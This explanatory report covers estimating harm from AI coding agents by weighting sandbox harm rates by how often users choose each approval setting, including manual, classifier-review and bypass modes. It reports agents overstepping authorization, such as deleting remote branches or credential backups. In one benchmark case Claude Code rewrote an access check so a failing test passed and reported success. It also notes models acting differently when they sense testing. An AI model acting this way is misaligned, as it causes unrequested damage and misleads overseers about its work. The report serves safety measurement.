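# Estimating real-world harm from AI agents by weighting sandbox results by users' approval settings

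## Approval settings and sandbox harm rates

AI coding agents use a language model to read files, edit code and run commands on a person's computer. Developers and outside researchers test how often these agents do damage, usually on an isolated machine with nobody approving the agent's actions. Ordinary users can have the agent ask before each action, have a second model approve actions, or turn the checks off. A harm rate measured with the checks off therefore reflects some people's use better than others'. One way to correct for this is to weight test results by how often people use each setting. Vendors have begun to publish these usage figures.

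### Agents, sessions and sandboxes

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code this way and lists among its tools the file system, a command shell, a browser and connections to outside services. On each pass through the loop, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command or edit a file. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the output to the model, and the loop continues until the task is done or the user stops it. A session is one conversation between a user and an agent, and may contain a single tool call or hundreds.

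Nothing happens on the computer until the program runs the call, and approval comes before that step. An approval setting determines which calls need permission and who gives it.

In testing, a sandbox is an isolated environment, typically a container or a virtual machine, that the tester fills with invented files and credentials and discards after the run. An agent can wipe a database there without causing any real loss. Product documentation also uses "sandbox" for a safety feature that restricts an agent during real work. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own machine inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this sandbox limits writing to the current project and keeps the network off. Here, that feature is called a "product sandbox", and "sandbox" alone means the test environment.

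A sandbox harm rate is the share of test runs in which the agent takes a harmful or unauthorized action. What counts as harmful depends on the test. Some testers plant hostile instructions in a web page or file and count how often the agent follows them, an attack known as prompt injection. Others give the agent a harmless task and look for overeager actions, meaning actions beyond what the user authorized. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define these formally. Let $\Sigma$ be the state of the environment and $A$ the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or by implication. Then an action $op$ is overeager when

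$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

An action meets the definition if it falls outside the authorization and either changes something or reads from $R_{\text{sensitive}}$, a list of private places such as SSH keys and the shell history. An agent that only talks about deleting a file does not meet it.

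To turn this into a rate, Qu and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios containing traps, which are automatic checks for particular forbidden outcomes. One scenario has the user ask for a tidy-up of a directory with five files in it: two pieces of trash, two project files and an old backup of the production credentials. A trap fires if the backup disappears. The harm rate is then

$$h = \frac{\text{runs in which at least one trap fires}}{\text{all runs}}$$

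A run that trips four traps counts the same as a run that trips one. The denominator includes only runs with an opportunity to overstep, because the benchmark admits a scenario only if a scripted overeager agent trips traps in it that a scripted cautious agent avoids. Much ordinary work may contain no such opportunity.

### One request under four settings

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out. Four of them run roughly from most to least human involvement: manual approval, accepting file edits, classifier review and bypass. (The remaining two are `plan`, for exploring code before changing it, and `dontAsk`, which refuses anything that would otherwise bring up a prompt and suits locked-down scripts.)

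Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log that shows how much the mode can matter. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in git, the version-control system most programmers use. It can be local (on one person's machine), remote (on a server that colleagues share), or both. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, but the user may well have meant only the local copies. Suppose the agent attempts the same deletion in each mode.

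Under manual approval, Claude Code reads files in the working directory and runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Other shell commands and most file edits need permission. Claude Code might therefore list the branches without asking, but it would need permission to delete them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows that the prompt displays the command's text and asks whether to proceed. The user can allow the command once, allow it and stop being asked about commands of that form, switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on. A refusal without a comment normally stops the turn. The branches survive if the user reads the command closely enough to notice that it targets the shared server.

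Two people in manual mode can have quite different protection, because either may have used the option to stop asking. That option saves an allow-rule, which for shell commands is permanent within that repository. Git deletes remote branches with `git push`, so a user who had once saved a rule covering every `git push` would see no prompt before deleting one.

How much protection an approval setting gives depends on the harm. The `acceptEdits` mode lets the agent edit files and run common filesystem commands, such as creating or moving a directory, without a prompt. Deleting a remote branch still requires a prompt, so for this request the mode protects the user as much as manual approval does. If the user had instead asked for a tidier configuration file and the agent had rewritten the wrong section, there would have been no prompt.

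In auto mode, Claude Code's version of classifier review, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. File reads and edits inside the project skip this classifier, while a shell command like the deletion goes to it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, or the output of tools, where injected instructions tend to arrive. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, and if that flags the call, it checks again with step-by-step reasoning.

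Anthropic says the classifier should block the deletion in the branch case because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant local branches. The agent receives the denial as if it were the tool call's output, with an instruction to find a safer path. It might then delete only local branches, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Allow-rules still apply before the classifier, except those broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing any Python command. If so, the saved `git push` rule would also let the deletion bypass the classifier.

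In bypass mode (`bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`), the deletion runs without a prompt, and the user learns of it afterward from the agent's closing report or from a colleague. Rules the user has written to forbid an action or require a prompt for it still apply, and Claude Code still stops by default before removing critical system paths. These checks don't protect git branches unless the user has written a rule that covers them.

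### The same settings in other products

Codex, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Copilot CLI offer comparable settings under other names. The matches in the table are approximate.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Manual (`default`) | `untrusted` approvals, `read-only` product sandbox | Supervised | `/permissions manual` |
| Accepting file edits | `acceptEdits` | `untrusted` approvals, `workspace-write` product sandbox | Accept file changes | `--allow-tool='write'` |
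| Classifier review | Auto mode (`auto`) | Auto-review | Approve for me | `/permissions assisted` |
| Bypass mode | `bypassPermissions` | Full Access | `--trust-all-tools` | `/permissions allow-all` |

Codex fits the table least well because it separates what the agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Its recommended preset for version-controlled projects falls between two rows, because the agent edits files and runs commands freely within the project but needs approval to go outside it or use the network. The branch request would run into these limits, since deleting remote branches needs the network and deleting local ones means writing to the project's `.git` directory, which the product sandbox makes read-only. If the user turns on Auto-review, a model decides on such requests instead of the user, but OpenAI specifies that routine actions already allowed inside the product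 sandbox get no review.

The products also handle doubtful cases differently under classifier review. In Claude Code, a block goes back to the agent, which tries something else. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, its model approves what it judges safe, blocks what it judges unsafe, and refers the rest to the user. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* that Copilot's assisted permissions automatically approve only requests that look clearly safe and send the others to the user. A harm rate for "classifier review" in one of these products would be an unreliable estimate for another.

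Allow-rules vary just as much in scope. When Kiro's command-line version prompts for `git stash pop`, a fairly harmless command, it can offer to save a rule for that exact command, for `git stash` with any arguments, or for `git` with any arguments. The last rule would also allow our branch deletion. GitHub warns that if a Copilot user approves the removal of one named file and extends that approval to the rest of the session, they allow every later use of the removal command in that session.

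### Why tests run with approval off

Testers turn off approval prompts partly for practical reasons. The benchmark by Qu and colleagues comprises about 7,500 runs, and someone would have to be present for each one to answer its prompts. Scripted runs of Claude Code have no interface for asking anyone a question. If the prompts were left on, an unanswered one would either stall the run or count as a refusal, and the harm rate would fall for reasons unrelated to the agent or to how people behave.

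The usual objection to bypass mode also doesn't apply in a disposable environment such as a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and Kiro's recommends allowing everything where the environment itself is the boundary, such as a container that the user discards after the run.

Testers also have a scientific reason to turn approval off, since a human or a classifier could stop some of the model's behavior before it is counted. Qu and colleagues describe their benchmark as running with the permission gate disabled, and they contrast it with evaluations that score permission classifiers. But they also call one of the four products they tested, the open-source agent OpenHands, an "ask-to-continue" framework, so their description may not apply equally to all four, and it is worth checking each product's approval setting.

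Capability researchers also often run agents without approval prompts, at least in the examples to hand. Most of the Claude Code launch commands in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) use `bypassPermissions`, and one uses `acceptEdits`. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran Claude Code with permissions skipped and Codex with prompts off, but the product sandbox still limited where Codex could write. Neither experiment measured harm, but the second shows that two agents can both run "without approval" while only one can write anywhere on the machine.

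Real sessions often include an approval step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations at runtime. In those sessions, a user may block a harmful action that a test with approval off would have counted as harm. But these sessions can't be assumed safe. Wang and colleagues argue that repeated prompts turn people into "OK-button machines", much as users learned to click through browser security warnings. An agent that is refused may also choose a safer route or look for another way to the same end. The harm rate measured with approval off is therefore a fairly direct estimate for sessions that bypass approval, if the tasks are comparable, but it needs some adjustment for other sessions.

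### Full auto-approve, bypass mode and auto mode

Any adjustment needs figures on which settings people use, but two of the relevant terms are easy to confuse. Full auto-approve is a measure of usage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how often users let Claude Code run without any manual approval. Bypass mode is a setting that users can select. It is an obvious way to produce a session without manual approval, but perhaps not the only one, since a session in which saved allow-rules covered every action might also fit that wording.

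In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions. None of the sessions in the February figures could have used it, because Anthropic did not introduce it until 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Someone who read "auto-approve" as "auto mode" would wrongly assume that a classifier reviewed actions in those sessions, and would underestimate the harm.

Other setting names are also easy to misread. Codex's Auto preset does not use a reviewing model unless the user separately turns on Auto-review. Kiro's Autopilot, since renamed Accept file changes, still prompts before running commands. In Claude Code's configuration files, the value `default` means manual approval, although auto mode has since become the usual starting mode.

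If a tester reran the same scenarios with approval settings assigned in the proportions in which people use them, the sandbox harm rate would essentially be the average of the rates under each setting, weighted by usage share. Calculating it requires a harm rate for every setting that more than a few people use, including the ones that testers normally switch off.

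## How reweighting works and what it assumes

Let $w_m$ be the usage share of approval setting $m$, and $h_m$ the sandbox harm rate under it. The shares add up to 1, and the reweighted estimate is

$$H = \sum_m w_m h_m$$

Suppose an agent does harm in 10% of test runs in bypass mode and in 4% of runs under manual approval. Users run 30% of their sessions in bypass mode and the other 70% under manual approval. Then

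$$H = 0.30 \times 10\% + 0.70 \times 4\% = 5.8\%$$

These numbers are invented, as are the variations on them below. In a real estimate, vendors' published shares would replace the 30% and 70%.

If one percentage point of share moves from manual approval to bypass mode, $H$ rises by a hundredth of the difference between the two rates, here 0.06 points. An error of ten points in the bypass share shifts the estimate by 0.6 points. If the rate under manual approval were 9%, the same error would shift the estimate by 0.1 points. The shares hardly matter when the settings have similar rates, so it makes sense to compare the rates before trying to measure the shares precisely.

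Sampling noise in the harm rates can easily be the bigger problem. With $n_m$ independent test runs under setting $m$, the standard error of $H$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum_m w_m^2 \, \frac{h_m(1-h_m)}{n_m}}$$

At 200 runs per setting, the 95% interval around 5.8% stretches from roughly 3.5% to 8.1%, even if the shares are exactly right.

### A method from mortality statistics

*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the arithmetic of reweighting to a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843, Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. A few weeks later, the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, so a district full of young people could look deadly just because more of the people who died there were young. He proposed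 calculating what each district's average age at death would have been if it had the same age distribution as the metropolis.

Statisticians now call this direct standardization. The standardized death rate is $\sum_i s_i \alpha_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of the standard population in age group $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the death rate of that age group in the district under study. $H$ is the same sum with approval settings in place of age groups and harm rates in place of death rates.

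Medical researchers do something similar when they apply a trial's results to patients who were not in it. These patients can differ a lot from the trial's participants. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites a finding that a set of HIV trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one large cohort. It also describes how Cole and Stuart (2010) modeled each person's probability of taking part in a trial and weighted participants by the inverse of that probability. Participants from groups that trials rarely enroll therefore count for more.

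With only a handful of approval settings, testers can find these probabilities without a model. If a fraction $t_m$ of all test runs used setting $m$, each of those runs gets the weight $w_m/t_m$, and the weighted average is again $H$. These weights can be large. If only 20 of 1,000 test runs used manual approval but 70% of real sessions do, each of those 20 runs gets a weight of 35, and one unlucky run moves the estimate noticeably. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control*, which reweighted a trial to resemble ordinary primary-care patients, faced the same problem and set a floor of 1% on its estimated probabilities to prevent extreme weights. AI testers can address the problem more easily by running more tests under the underrepresented setting.

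Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general version, which they call a transport formula. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, the asterisk marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that the researchers assigned treatment $x$ instead of letting patients choose. The effect at each age comes from Los Angeles and the age distribution from New York. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this looks like routine standardization, but they are interested in why anyone should expect the effect at a given age to be the same in both cities.

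They replace age with language proficiency to show how the expectation can fail. Suppose proficiency doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it tracks age, which nobody recorded. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If proficiency differs because ages differ, some reweighting may be necessary. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so deciding whether to reweight requires knowing why proficiency differs.

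An approval setting affects the outcome directly, because an approval prompt gives someone a chance to stop a bad command. It also reflects who the user is and what they are working on. A tester who assigns settings to runs measures only the direct effect.

### Conditions for a correct estimate

Reweighting needs test runs for every approval setting that people use. A strict version of this requirement applies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often a language model gives a harmful reply to a particular request when such replies may be as rare as one in ten thousand. The method samples replies from a version of the model made less safe, then weights each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples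 than brute force. It works only if the altered model can produce every reply that the original can, since a reply that never appears in the sample can't be weighted. The same problem arises when an approval setting has no test runs. Dropping that setting and rescaling the other shares to add up to 1 assumes that its harm rate equals the average of the others.

Reweighting also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox as on users' machines. Under manual approval, it also assumes that the tester's stand-in answers prompts as real users would. If the stand-in reads every command carefully and real users don't, the 4% is too low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. Kaur also shows that without some assumption linking test to use, even a test that finds no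 harm puts no upper limit on harm in use. For example, an agent might fail only on one kind of input, which makes up a tiny part of the test but nearly all of real use. The test would probably find no failures, but the agent would fail almost constantly in use.

That is an extreme case, but tests do differ from ordinary use. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used chatbot safety benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real users' queries. This gap may be excusable in a benchmark meant to resemble attacks, since ordinary queries are the wrong comparison for it. But the gap would matter for overeager actions, because they happen during ordinary work.

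Finally, among tasks with the same measured features, the choice of setting must be unrelated to risk. Keiding and Clayton call the equivalent condition in epidemiology conditional exchangeability. It means, for example, that within an age group, people who were exposed to something would have had the same risk without it as people who weren't exposed. For agents, the features might be the programming language and the type of request. Suppose developers with production passwords on their machines avoid bypass mode, and the tester has no record of who has such passwords. Sessions with the same measured features then differ in risk depending on the setting, because those outside bypass mode more often run on machines with production passwords.

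### When the mix of tasks differs by setting

The resulting error has an exact form. Let $x$ be the type of task, $p(x \mid m)$ the proportion of real sessions under setting $m$ that involve it, and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ its proportion of the test runs, which the tester keeps the same for every setting. If the agent does harm at the rate $h_m(x)$ in both test and use, the real rate minus the estimate is

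$$\sum_m w_m \sum_x \left[\,p(x \mid m) - p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\right] h_m(x)$$

For each setting, the terms in brackets add up to zero across all task types. A setting therefore contributes no error if its real mix of tasks matches the test's, or if every task is equally risky under it.

Now suppose half of the test runs involve risky tasks, on which the agent does harm 20% of the time in bypass mode and 8% of the time under manual approval. The other half are routine and never lead to harm. This reproduces the original rates of 10% and 4%. In real use, manual sessions have the same half-and-half mix, but only a quarter of bypass sessions involve risky tasks, perhaps because people turn the checks off mainly for work they consider safe. Bypass sessions are then half as risky as the test suggested:

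$$H = 0.30 \times 5\% + 0.70 \times 4\% = 4.3\%$$

The original estimate was 1.5 points too high. The difference between the two settings has also shrunk from six points to one, so the usage share now has little effect on the estimate.

Matching the test to real work as a whole would only partly fix this. Across all the sessions in the example, 42.5% involve risky tasks. A tester who used that mix would measure 8.5% in bypass mode and 3.4% under manual approval, and would report 4.9%. The remaining error of about 0.6 points comes from how tasks sort themselves between settings. With two settings, bypass $b$ and manual approval $a$, and $p(x)$ for the overall mix, it equals

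$$w_b \sum_x \left[\,p(x \mid b) - p(x)\,\right]\left[\,h_b(x) - h_a(x)\,\right]$$

This would be zero if manual approval prevented the same number of points of harm on every task. In the example, it prevents twelve points on risky tasks and none on routine ones. A similar difference seems likely in practice, since an approval prompt can't reduce harm on tasks that wouldn't have caused any.

The correction could equally go the other way. If people skip approval on long, complicated jobs because the prompts get tiresome, and three quarters of bypass sessions are risky, $H$ becomes 7.3%.

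A tester who knew the mix of tasks under each setting could weight by both setting and task, using $\sum_m \sum_x w_m\, p(x \mid m)\, h_m(x)$. Separate tables of sessions by setting and by task would not be enough, because many joint breakdowns of settings and tasks fit the same two tables. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* makes the similar point that, for medical trials, summary statistics on the target population are generally not enough for weighting unless they include the joint distribution and the characteristics fall into a few categories. The paper mainly covers the case where nobody has recorded an important characteristic in the target population. The usual response is to vary the unknown quantity over a plausible range and see how much the answer changes. If bypass sessions could be anywhere from half to twice as risky as the test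 runs, $H$ ranges from 4.3% to 8.8%.

### Exposure

All of these estimates are still far too high as estimates of harm per real session if the test contains only situations where harm is possible, as Qu and colleagues' benchmark does. Exposure, written $e$, is the share of real sessions in which harm of the tested kind is possible at all. If $e$ is the same under every setting, the harm rate per real session is

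$$e \sum_m w_m h_m$$

With 5% exposure, the original 5.8% becomes 0.29%.

Exposure is formally another difference in task mix, with "harm possible" and "harm impossible" as the two types of task. It is treated separately because usage shares don't measure it and its effect can be much larger. Reweighting by setting always gives an estimate between the lowest and highest rates, here 4% and 10%, whereas accounting for exposure could divide that estimate by twenty or by a thousand.

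In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make this kind of adjustment for chatbots. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful test requests by how common such requests are in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (80.6%) and those involving violence or extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat, and violence or extremism 0.79%. The estimated frequency of requests the model would fail to refuse was therefore 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, almost a tenfold difference. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample and that they aim to estimate orders of magnitude.

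To estimate a platform's legal costs from copyright violations, they also needed to know how often users try to trick a model into reproducing protected text. No reliable figure existed, so they used the frequency of attempts to trick a model for any purpose, about 1% of queries. Exposure for coding agents will probably be even harder to measure. Whether a session offers the chance to delete the only backup of a password file depends on what is in the directory, which the user's request alone may not reveal.

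Exposure may also differ by setting. Suppose harm is possible in 10% of bypass sessions and 5% of manual ones. The harm rate per real session is then $0.30 \times 10\% \times 10\% + 0.70 \times 5\% \times 4\% = 0.44\%$. Bypass mode accounts for 30% of all sessions but 46% of those where harm is possible, and 46% is the correct weight for its harm rate in the test.

Comparing two agents may not require a figure for exposure. If exposure is the same for both, it cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. It is still needed to estimate how many incidents to expect. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply produces about one a day. At a rate of 0.29%, a million sessions would produce 2,900 harmful ones.

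### Users, sessions and actions

Estimating the harm rate per session requires each approval setting's share of sessions, but vendors may instead report shares of users or actions. Suppose 20 of 100 users always work in bypass mode and 80 always use manual approval. The bypass users each run ten sessions a week, with 60 actions per session. The others average two and a half sessions a week, with 20 actions per session. Bypass mode then accounts for 20% of users, 50% of sessions and 75% of actions. If the harm rate per session is 10% in bypass mode and 4% under manual approval, weighting by sessions gives the correct overall rate of 7.0%, while weighting by users gives 5.2% and weighting by actions gives 8.5%.

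A per-action harm rate can be converted to a per-session rate, but the result depends heavily on session length. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 2% in a session of 20 actions and about 18% in a session of 200. A test made of short tasks will therefore understate the risk of long sessions, even if the agent behaves identically in both.

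Published results can change considerably with the unit counted. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) re-scored a model that flags unsafe agent actions. They used F1, a measure that rises as the model catches more unsafe actions and falls as it raises more false alarms. The score was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally. Counting by step gave the harmful interactions in the dataset extra weight because they averaged more than seven steps, while the harmless ones averaged fewer than two.

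Sometimes the published figures don't permit a conversion. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts were counted as having produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the more relevant rate because users receive responses. The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. Angell and colleagues found that the open model Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

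Some sessions change setting partway through, as when Claude Code drops from auto mode to manual approval after repeated blocks. If an analyst counted these sessions under manual approval, that category would fill up with sessions in which the agent had already attempted something dubious. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple transport formula fails when the weighting variable is a result of the treatment. Counting each session under its starting setting avoids this problem, provided that testers let their runs switch in the same way.

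### Bounds when a share or rate is missing

Because $H$ is a weighted average, it lies between the lowest and highest harm rates. If the rate is 4% under manual approval and 10% in bypass mode, then with no usage data, $H$ is between 4% and 10%. Partial information narrows the range. If a vendor says only that between 20% and 40% of sessions use bypass mode, $H$ is between 5.2% and 6.4%. If the vendor gives 30% for bypass mode but combines manual approval with classifier review, and the rate under classifier review is 2%, $H$ is between 4.4% and 5.8%.

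A missing harm rate usually makes the estimate of $H$ less certain. Suppose the tester has measured only bypass mode, at 10%, and 70% of sessions use manual approval while the rest use bypass mode. If nothing is known about harm under manual approval, $H$ could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. If manual approval never increases the harm rate, the upper limit falls to 10%. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because an agent whose command the user refuses may find a more dangerous way to do the same thing.

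The range shrinks further with an estimate of the pass-through fraction $f_m$, the fraction of harmful actions that still run under setting $m$. If each harmful run contains a single harmful action, then $h_m = f_m h_b$, where $h_b$ is the rate in bypass mode, and

$$H = h_b \sum_m w_m f_m$$

In the original example, $f$ is 1 for bypass mode and 0.4 for manual approval. Changing the manual approval fraction by 0.1 changes $H$ by 0.7 points. If the agent makes two independent attempts in a session, each with a 0.4 chance of getting through, 64% of those sessions end in harm, so multiplying by 0.4 underestimates the harm.

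A measured rate of zero should also enter the calculation as a range. Kaur calculates that zero harmful results in 520 independent trials leaves a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. With zero harmful results in only 100 runs under manual approval, the bound is just under 3%, so $H$ lies between 3.0% and 5.1% if the bypass rate is exactly 10%. Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less information than independent runs. If 100 runs consist of ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur cites makes them equivalent to about 53 independent runs.

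When several inputs are uncertain, combining their extremes gives a range for the result. If the bypass share is between 20% and 40% and the rate under manual approval is between 2% and 6%, $H$ is between 3.6% and 7.6%, a factor of about two. If exposure is also uncertain, between 1% and 10%, the harm rate per real session is between 0.036% and 0.76%, a factor of about twenty.

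## Controlled tests of harm under each approval setting

Researchers have mostly measured either what agents do with approval off or how many harmful actions a person or classifier would stop. A reweighted estimate requires combining the two measurements.

### Harm rates with approval off

Qu and colleagues published OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of overeager actions, in May 2026. Its 500 scenarios are variations on 101 expert-designed ones in 24 categories, which include deleting too much during a cleanup, collecting passwords and disabling safety checks. The researchers ran the scenarios in Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and Google's Gemini CLI, with several language models in each product, for a total of 15 product-model pairings.

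The program checks the traps by applying fixed rules to the agent's shell commands, its calls to built-in file-reading and editing tools, and snapshots of the files before and after. In one scenario, a test fails with the message "unauthorized" and the user asks the agent to make it pass. One trap fires if the agent removes the access check from the code, and another fires if it rewrites the check to let everyone in. Claude Code rewrote the check and reported that the test now passed.

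Fixed rules are reproducible, but they can flag runs wrongly. Human annotators reviewed 50 runs and agreed with 19 of the 25 that the traps had flagged. They found no overeager runs that the traps had missed. The false alarms came mainly from the category on race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of operations). In a repeat of the benchmark, that category contributed about 2 percentage points of Claude Code's 12.4% rate and nothing to OpenHands' 2.3%.

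Between 5.4% and 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI tripped a trap, depending on the product and model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The 27.7% rate is for Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it needs some caution because the other results for that pairing don't fit 500 runs. Qu and colleagues list 14 firings of critical traps but also report that 8.8% of runs tripped at least one, which would be 44 runs.

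The rates also depend on how serious an action must be to count. Codex with Sonnet 4.6 tripped some trap in 5.4% of runs and a critical one, for example by destroying the only copy of production credentials, in 0.6%. Codex with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tripped some trap in 13.5% of runs and a critical one in 7.6%. GLM-4.6 therefore looks two and a half times as risky as Sonnet when all traps count, and nearly thirteen times as risky when only critical ones do.

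### Why the gap between products is not a gap between settings

Qu and colleagues tested OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex with approval switched off, so their results compare products rather than approval settings. They credit OpenHands' low rates to its "ask-to-continue" gating, but their appendix shows that they disabled confirmation in OpenHands too (`security.confirmation_mode=false`). In one run, OpenHands deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" without asking anyone.

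Those products differ in their built-in instructions and tools. The test conditions also differed somewhat, since OpenHands had 600 seconds per run and the others had 300, and Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any of the others, so its low rate wasn't a result of doing less work. Something about the product may well make agents more cautious, but the experiment isn't evidence that the approval step does, because that step was switched off.

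A follow-up by an overlapping team gives another reason for doubt. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran the same four products with five models each, for 10,000 runs in all. They counted 19.51% of the runs as overeager, with rates from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands went from the most cautious product to the least cautious, even with the same model:

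| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The main reason is probably a change in scoring. SNARE counts a run as overeager if a trap fires or if the run ends with any file added or deleted that the task didn't call for. The second condition can catch stealthy changes that the traps weren't designed to detect, but it also counts changes that the user would have been happy with. This condition seems to account for most of the 19.51%, since traps alone fired in an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs at each stage of the experiment.

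SNARE also deliberately searches for scenarios that elicit unwanted behavior. After trying a minimum number of scenarios in each category, it favors the kinds that have already elicited such behavior from the agent under test. It also adds pressure or temptation, such as a claim that a demo starts in five minutes, a note that the request comes from the chief technology officer, or a bait file containing a cloud access key. Qu and colleagues therefore describe their results as elicitation rates, not estimates of how common the behavior is. In the notation of the previous section, SNARE's $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ gives risky scenarios more weight than they have in real work. Its 19.51% is therefore a poor choice for the bypass-mode rate in a reweighted estimate, although it shows how much the measured rate can change when testers change the scoring and the scenarios.

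### When the request states its limits

The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of product. For OverEager-Bench, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether the request included a block of text stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 tripped no traps with the block, but tripped traps in 17.1% of scenarios without it. With two other models, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

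Their explanation is that an agent with written limits only has to compare its actions with the text, while an agent without them has to work out what the user would accept. A tester who writes the limits into every prompt will therefore miss most of the problem the test was supposed to measure.

The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, which also varies four other features of each scenario. There, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 had a rate of 11.8% when the limits were explicit and 14.4% when nothing indicated them. The researchers picked the 76 paired scenarios by hand, and they regard the 17-point jump as an upper bound for especially sensitive cases. One of the rates without the block also varied by random seed, from 21.1% with one to 6.6% with another.

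About a third of the full benchmark's scenarios state the limits, a third hint at them and a third leave them out. The designers chose those proportions to make comparisons easy. If real users state limits less often, the benchmark's average will be somewhat too low for them, whichever approval setting they use.

### What people stop under manual approval

Neither benchmark involves anyone approving or refusing actions. Anthropic tested that step with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed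 text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two points either way. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, although people who clicked through 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

The decline affects the pass-through fraction. In a session with 200 prompts, 150 come after the fiftieth. If harmful actions are equally likely at any point, the 5% figure applies to most of that session, and the overall 13.6% is too optimistic.

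Yan (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan recruited people from outside the software industry and analyzed results from 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's goals required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

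In one group, 34 participants had to allow or refuse every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 overreach actions they saw (40.3%) and 94% of the actions that the task required, so they distinguished between the two reasonably well.

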